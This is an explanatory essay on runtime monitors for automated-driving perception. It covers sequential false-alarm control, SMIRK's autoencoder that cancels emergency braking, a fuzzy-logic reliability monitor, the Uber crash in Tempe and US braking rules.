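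Koutsoukos averages *M* over all values of ε, but a single value such as 0.5 shows how it works. A frame with a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the evidence by 5, and one at 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. With an alarm threshold of 100, three frames at 0.01 are enough to raise the alarm, and so is a single frame at 0.00002. Ordinary frames in between reduce the evidence without resetting it to zero.

If the frames are independent and come from the same source as the calibration data, each factor averages 1. The chance that *M* ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, however long the drive lasts. This guarantee also fails when frames resemble each other. If the car enters an unusual but harmless tunnel where every frame has a p-value of 0.05, *M* more than doubles with each frame and passes 100 after six frames, or 0.6 seconds.

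Koutsoukos therefore computes *M* over a short sliding window, so that old evidence drops out. This works only if frames arrive much faster than the scene changes and differ mainly by random noise. Another version keeps a cumulative sum,

*S*<sub>t</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>t−1</sub> + *M*<sub>t−1</sub> − δ),

and raises an alarm when *S* passes a threshold. The constant δ pulls the sum back towards zero during ordinary driving, so a brief disturbance fades while a lasting one builds up.

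A designer can also limit the probability of a false alarm over a whole trip instead of a single frame. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) does this for a monitor that checks a learned safety condition. As long as the condition is valid, the probability of any alarm during an episode is at most α. If each episode were a ten-minute drive and α were 1%, there would be at most 0.06 false alarms an hour on average. Another parameter, *a*, can make early false alarms rarer. It limits the probability of a false alarm by step *t* of a *K*-step episode to α*a*<sup>−(*K*−*t*)</sup>. With α = 5%, *a* = 1.01 and 100 steps, the limit for the first half is about 3%. However, the monitor may then take longer to detect an early fault.

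Examining more frames does not help much if each contains little evidence of an error. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) monitor a laser-based detector for missed road users in the corridor ahead of the car. Their monitor summarises the detector's internal activations and examines four frames together, half a second apart. The detector missed at least one road user in 918 of 6,019 test frames. When set to catch 95% of these, a comparable single-frame monitor also flagged 81.8% of the frames without a miss, and the four-frame monitor flagged 75.9%. At two frames a second, the four-frame monitor would still raise about 4,600 false alarms an hour. When set to catch only half of the frames with a miss, it would have a false-alarm rate of 23.9%, or about 1,460 an hour.

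### SMIRK: a rejection that cancels the brakes

SMIRK is an open-source emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents its complete safety case, the structured argument and evidence that it is acceptably safe. SMIRK handles only very simple conditions: a rural road in clear daylight, a car speed of up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

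When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a YOLOv5 network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, an autoencoder monitor checks the part of the image inside the detection box and rejects the detection if the reconstruction error is too high. If the monitor accepts the detection and it also passes a simple check for physical plausibility, the car brakes as hard as it can.

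When the monitor rejects a detection, SMIRK does not brake and the driver remains in control. This can prevent unnecessary braking, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking. The monitor cannot catch pedestrians the network misses, because it only examines images in which the network has found one. If it rejects a correct detection, it makes SMIRK miss a pedestrian that the network had found.

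Borg and colleagues treat both ghost braking and missed pedestrians as hazards. Ghost braking can be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. They rate a missed pedestrian as more severe, with a high risk of death, but more controllable because the driver can still brake. However, SMIRK has no interface to tell the driver about a rejection, and a driver relying on the system would have less than four seconds to notice that the car was not braking.

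The YOLO network reports a pedestrian if its confidence is at least 0.448, a value chosen to limit false detections on validation data. The autoencoder's threshold is a reconstruction error of 0.004, at which it rejects about as many validation images as there were outliers. The monitor checks only objects at least 10 metres away, because its results at closer range were highly unreliable.

The researchers tested SMIRK on two sets of simulated images, with different human figures and basic shapes in each. The shapes stand in for objects that should not trigger the brakes. The table shows the monitor's effect on detections within 80 metres.

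| Test set | Figures and shapes | False detections removed | Correct detections lost | Alarm precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test | Casually dressed woman, business-casual man, sphere, cone | 431 of 444 | 20 of 101,320 | 96% |
| Independent verification | Businesswoman, male construction worker, child, cube, pyramid | 307 of 330 | 2,762 of 151,976 | 10% |

The monitor removed about 20 false detections for every correct one it lost on the internal test, but on the verification set it lost nine correct detections for every false one it removed.

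The construction worker accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 lost detections. The monitor rejected 3.8% of the correct detections of him, compared with 0.3% for the child and 0.02% for the businesswoman. The autoencoder was trained on a casually dressed man, a business-casual woman and a businessman, so the monitor probably rejected the worker more often because his clothing was unlike theirs. A real road worker would be among the pedestrians most likely to be standing in the road.

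All the detections lost to the monitor were within 50 metres, where the share of images with a missed pedestrian rose from 0.18% to 3.2%, still below the permitted 7%. The monitor also reduced the share of images with false detections from 0.21%, which exceeded SMIRK's limit of 0.1%, to 0.015%.

The safety case also limits repeated misses. Its text allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-frame sequences, but the limit in the results table is 3%. The detector alone had such misses in 0.13% of sequences. The monitored system had them in 2.3%, which is within the table's limit but over the text's.

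The nine-to-one ratio depends on the mix of images, 97% of which show pedestrians. Across all distances, the detector mistook a shape for a pedestrian in about 7.4% of the shape images, and the monitor rejected all of these mistakes. It also cancelled correct detections in 1.4% of the pedestrian images. If a false detection and a cancelled correct one were equally harmful, the monitor would be worth using once shapes appeared in more than about one image in six. On a real road, harmless objects may well outnumber pedestrians, but they would also be more varied than cubes and pyramids.

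Once SMIRK's monitor rejects an object, the object stays rejected whatever later frames show, so a single false alarm on a pedestrian means the car never brakes for that person. Without this rule, the false alarm would delay braking by a tenth of a second, or about two metres at 70 km/h. The rule is the opposite of requiring three alarms in a row, and it suits a system whose designers worry more about ghost braking than about missed pedestrians.

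The distance at which the first check happens provides some protection. At 70 km/h, a car is four seconds from a stationary pedestrian at 78 metres, where the monitor lost no correct detections. The first check falls within 50 metres only if the car is travelling below about 45 km/h or the pedestrian steps out late.

SMIRK also braked at the first possible moment in all 25 scripted pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23 of them. It never braked for a shape. Another round with slightly different positions and speeds was also successful. But 50 successful runs do not rule out a false-alarm rate of 1.8%, the average on the verification images within 80 metres. At that rate, 50 independent runs would still have a 40% chance of producing no false alarms.

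### A monitor that learns from weather and light

In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) built a monitor that people can read as a set of rules. It uses the weather, type of road, time of day, and the image's brightness, contrast and blur to predict whether an object detector will miss something. The detector was a large pre-trained YOLOv5 model, and the images came from the BDD100K driving dataset.

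The monitor groups similar conditions into "dataclouds", each with a typical example at its centre. An image with conditions **o** belongs to the cloud around the example **p** to the degree

μ = 1 / (1 + ‖**o** − **p**‖²/σ²),

where σ² reflects how widely the cloud spreads. Membership is 1 at the centre and falls gradually with distance, which is why the method counts as fuzzy logic. Each cloud has a rule that predicts whether the detector will be reliable in those conditions. The monitor learns from one image at a time, so engineers can update it when they retrain the detector.

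Training produced ten clouds. Two of them, representing dark city streets on clear nights and overcast city streets by day, predicted unreliable detection. Salvi and colleagues excluded both from the system's permitted conditions and tested the monitor on the remaining images, about 87% of the 2,626 in the validation set. They compared it with a random monitor and three standard classifiers: Gaussian naive Bayes, a decision tree and a neural network.

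They report safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost, as in the runway experiment. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same error rate for every monitor, but in the published tables they do not. The figures for the four trained monitors are consistent if the test set had about 2,292 images and some of the shares were mistakenly calculated by dividing by 2,626. The next table gives the counts under that assumption. A miss is hazardous if it involves a car stopped in the region ahead.

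| Monitor | Images with a miss caught, of 1,088 | Correct results rejected, of 1,204 | Hazardous misses caught, of 13 | Other images rejected in the hazard test, of 2,279 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 530 | 619 | 4 | 1,132 |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 423 | 477 | 5 | 895 |
| Decision tree | 508 | 542 | 3 | 1,039 |
| Neural network | 75 | 114 | 11 | 1,762 |
| Fuzzy logic | 46 | 38 | 0 | 84 |

The fuzzy monitor preserved availability far better than the others, but it rarely raised an alarm. It caught 4% of the images with a miss and none of the hazardous misses. 55% of its alarms were correct, compared with an error rate of 47%, but the difference could be due to chance because there were only 84 alarms. In the second test, the neural network caught 11 of the 13 hazardous misses, but it also rejected 77% of the other images. Rejecting images at random at that rate would have caught about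 ten.

Salvi and colleagues attribute the low safety gain to the system already operating only where the detector is reliable, and they conclude that the monitor can improve safety without reducing availability much. The hazard results do not support the claim that it can improve safety, because the safety gain was zero, and having no monitor would have produced the same result without rejecting any images. The rules may still help decide in advance where the car should operate, which was the study's other purpose.

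Weather and brightness also seem poorly suited to predicting which misses are hazardous, because they don't indicate whether a stopped car is ahead. A single missed frame may be harmless. In the study's driving scenario, the tracking software loses an object only after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. A monitor that reacted to every miss would often interrupt the drive for an error that the tracker could tolerate.

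### The one-second delay in Tempe

A fatal crash in 2018 shows how concern about false alarms can influence a system's design. On the night of 18 March, an Uber test vehicle in automated mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in 2019 in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

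The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would cross its path. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed its response for one second because Uber's developers worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. They intended the delay to give the system time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over.

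When the second had passed, the system was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound a warning and slow down gradually. The warning came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. At that speed, a car covers about 17 metres in one second. Full braking at the moment of recognition might not have stopped the car in time, but it would probably have made the impact much slower.

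The delay was part of the software that decided how to respond to a hazard. It was not an OOD monitor, and no component rejected a prediction because the image looked unfamiliar. The perception failures began several seconds before the delay. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road while distracted by a mobile phone as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

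The case is still relevant to runtime monitors because waiting a second has the same effect as requiring ten alarms in a row at 10 frames a second. Uber relied on the operator to intervene during the delay, much as SMIRK relies on the driver after a rejection. Uber later removed the delay.

### Unnecessary braking and the US rule

*Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), an earlier study of SMIRK, notes that incorrect emergency braking might cause rear-end collisions. Suppose two cars are travelling at 70 km/h, one second apart, and the one in front brakes at 8 m/s². If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the cars collide with a speed difference of 12 m/s, or 43 km/h. SMIRK's permitted conditions exclude other traffic, so its tests could not reveal this danger.

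Drivers have reported such events in production cars. In February 2022 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of unexpected automatic braking. Six complaints alleged collisions with minor injuries. Complaints do not establish the rate of unnecessary braking, because many drivers never file one and some who do misjudge whether the braking was necessary.

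NHTSA's safety standard for automatic emergency braking, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127*, addresses both kinds of failure. As issued in May 2024, it requires new cars and light trucks to brake for vehicles and pedestrians, and manufacturers must generally comply by September 2029. An industry group challenged the rule in federal court in January 2025.

The 2024 rule includes two false-activation tests. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and in the other it passes between two parked cars. The system may not add more than 0.25 g of braking, about 2.5 m/s², in either test. When NHTSA proposed the tests, it described them as a baseline that could not eliminate false activations. They check two known triggers but do not measure false alarms per hour, so a car could pass both and still brake unnecessarily for shadows or bridges.

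The tests also do not measure the monitor's effect separately from the rest of the system. A monitor like SMIRK's would help a car pass the false-activation tests by cancelling detections, but the same cancellations could make the car fail the pedestrian tests. The outcome would depend heavily on how closely the test dummy resembled the monitor's training data.

### When a false alarm is more than an inconvenience

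If the fallback is safe, a false alarm may be only an inconvenience. A slow delivery robot that stops on an empty pavement loses a few seconds, and its operator can reasonably accept many such stops to prevent one collision. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* similarly treats a low false-alarm rate as a matter of availability.

In traffic, stopping is not always safe, and a small risk adds up when alarms are frequent. If one in 10,000 unnecessary brakings caused a crash, a car that braked unnecessarily 360 times an hour would crash about every 28 hours. A car that braked unnecessarily once every 28 hours would crash about every 280,000 hours. Raising *r*, the penalty for a rejection, can account for this risk in the break-even rule. For SMIRK, where the fallback is not to brake, *r* has to include the chance that the driver also fails to stop for a pedestrian.

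Frequent false alarms can also make people less likely to respond to real ones. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, had people do a demanding task while alarms of different reliability sounded. Most participants' response rates roughly matched the proportion of alarms that were genuine. A driver who did this with the earlier monitor, which raised 610 alarms to catch 120 errors, would respond to about a fifth of the alarms. If the driver could not tell which alarms were justified, only about 24 of the 120 caught errors would get a response.

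That was a laboratory task, and drivers can often see whether an alarm makes sense. *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response to imperfect collision warning systems* (Lees and Lee, 2007) tested this in a driving simulator. Warnings with no apparent cause reduced trust and compliance. Unnecessary warnings with an understandable cause, such as a car ahead that briefly braked, did not, and could even increase trust. A monitor that reacts to an odd texture or an unusual activation pattern is more likely to produce warnings with no apparent cause.

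Drivers also switch systems off. In *Observed activation status of lane departure warning and forward collision warning of Honda vehicles at dealership service centers*, Reagan and McCartt (2016) found that lane-departure warning was on in only about a third of the cars brought in for servicing, while forward-collision warning was on in nearly all of them. They did not measure false alarms, so annoyance at justified but frequent warnings may explain much of the difference. Whatever the reason, drivers who turn a system off do not get the safety benefit measured with it on.

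The case for treating false alarms as a safety risk is therefore stronger for cars in traffic. The evidence on human responses applies mainly to monitors that warn the driver or ask for a takeover. A monitor that silently cancels braking cannot make the driver tired of false alarms, but it also gives the driver no warning when it has made a mistake.
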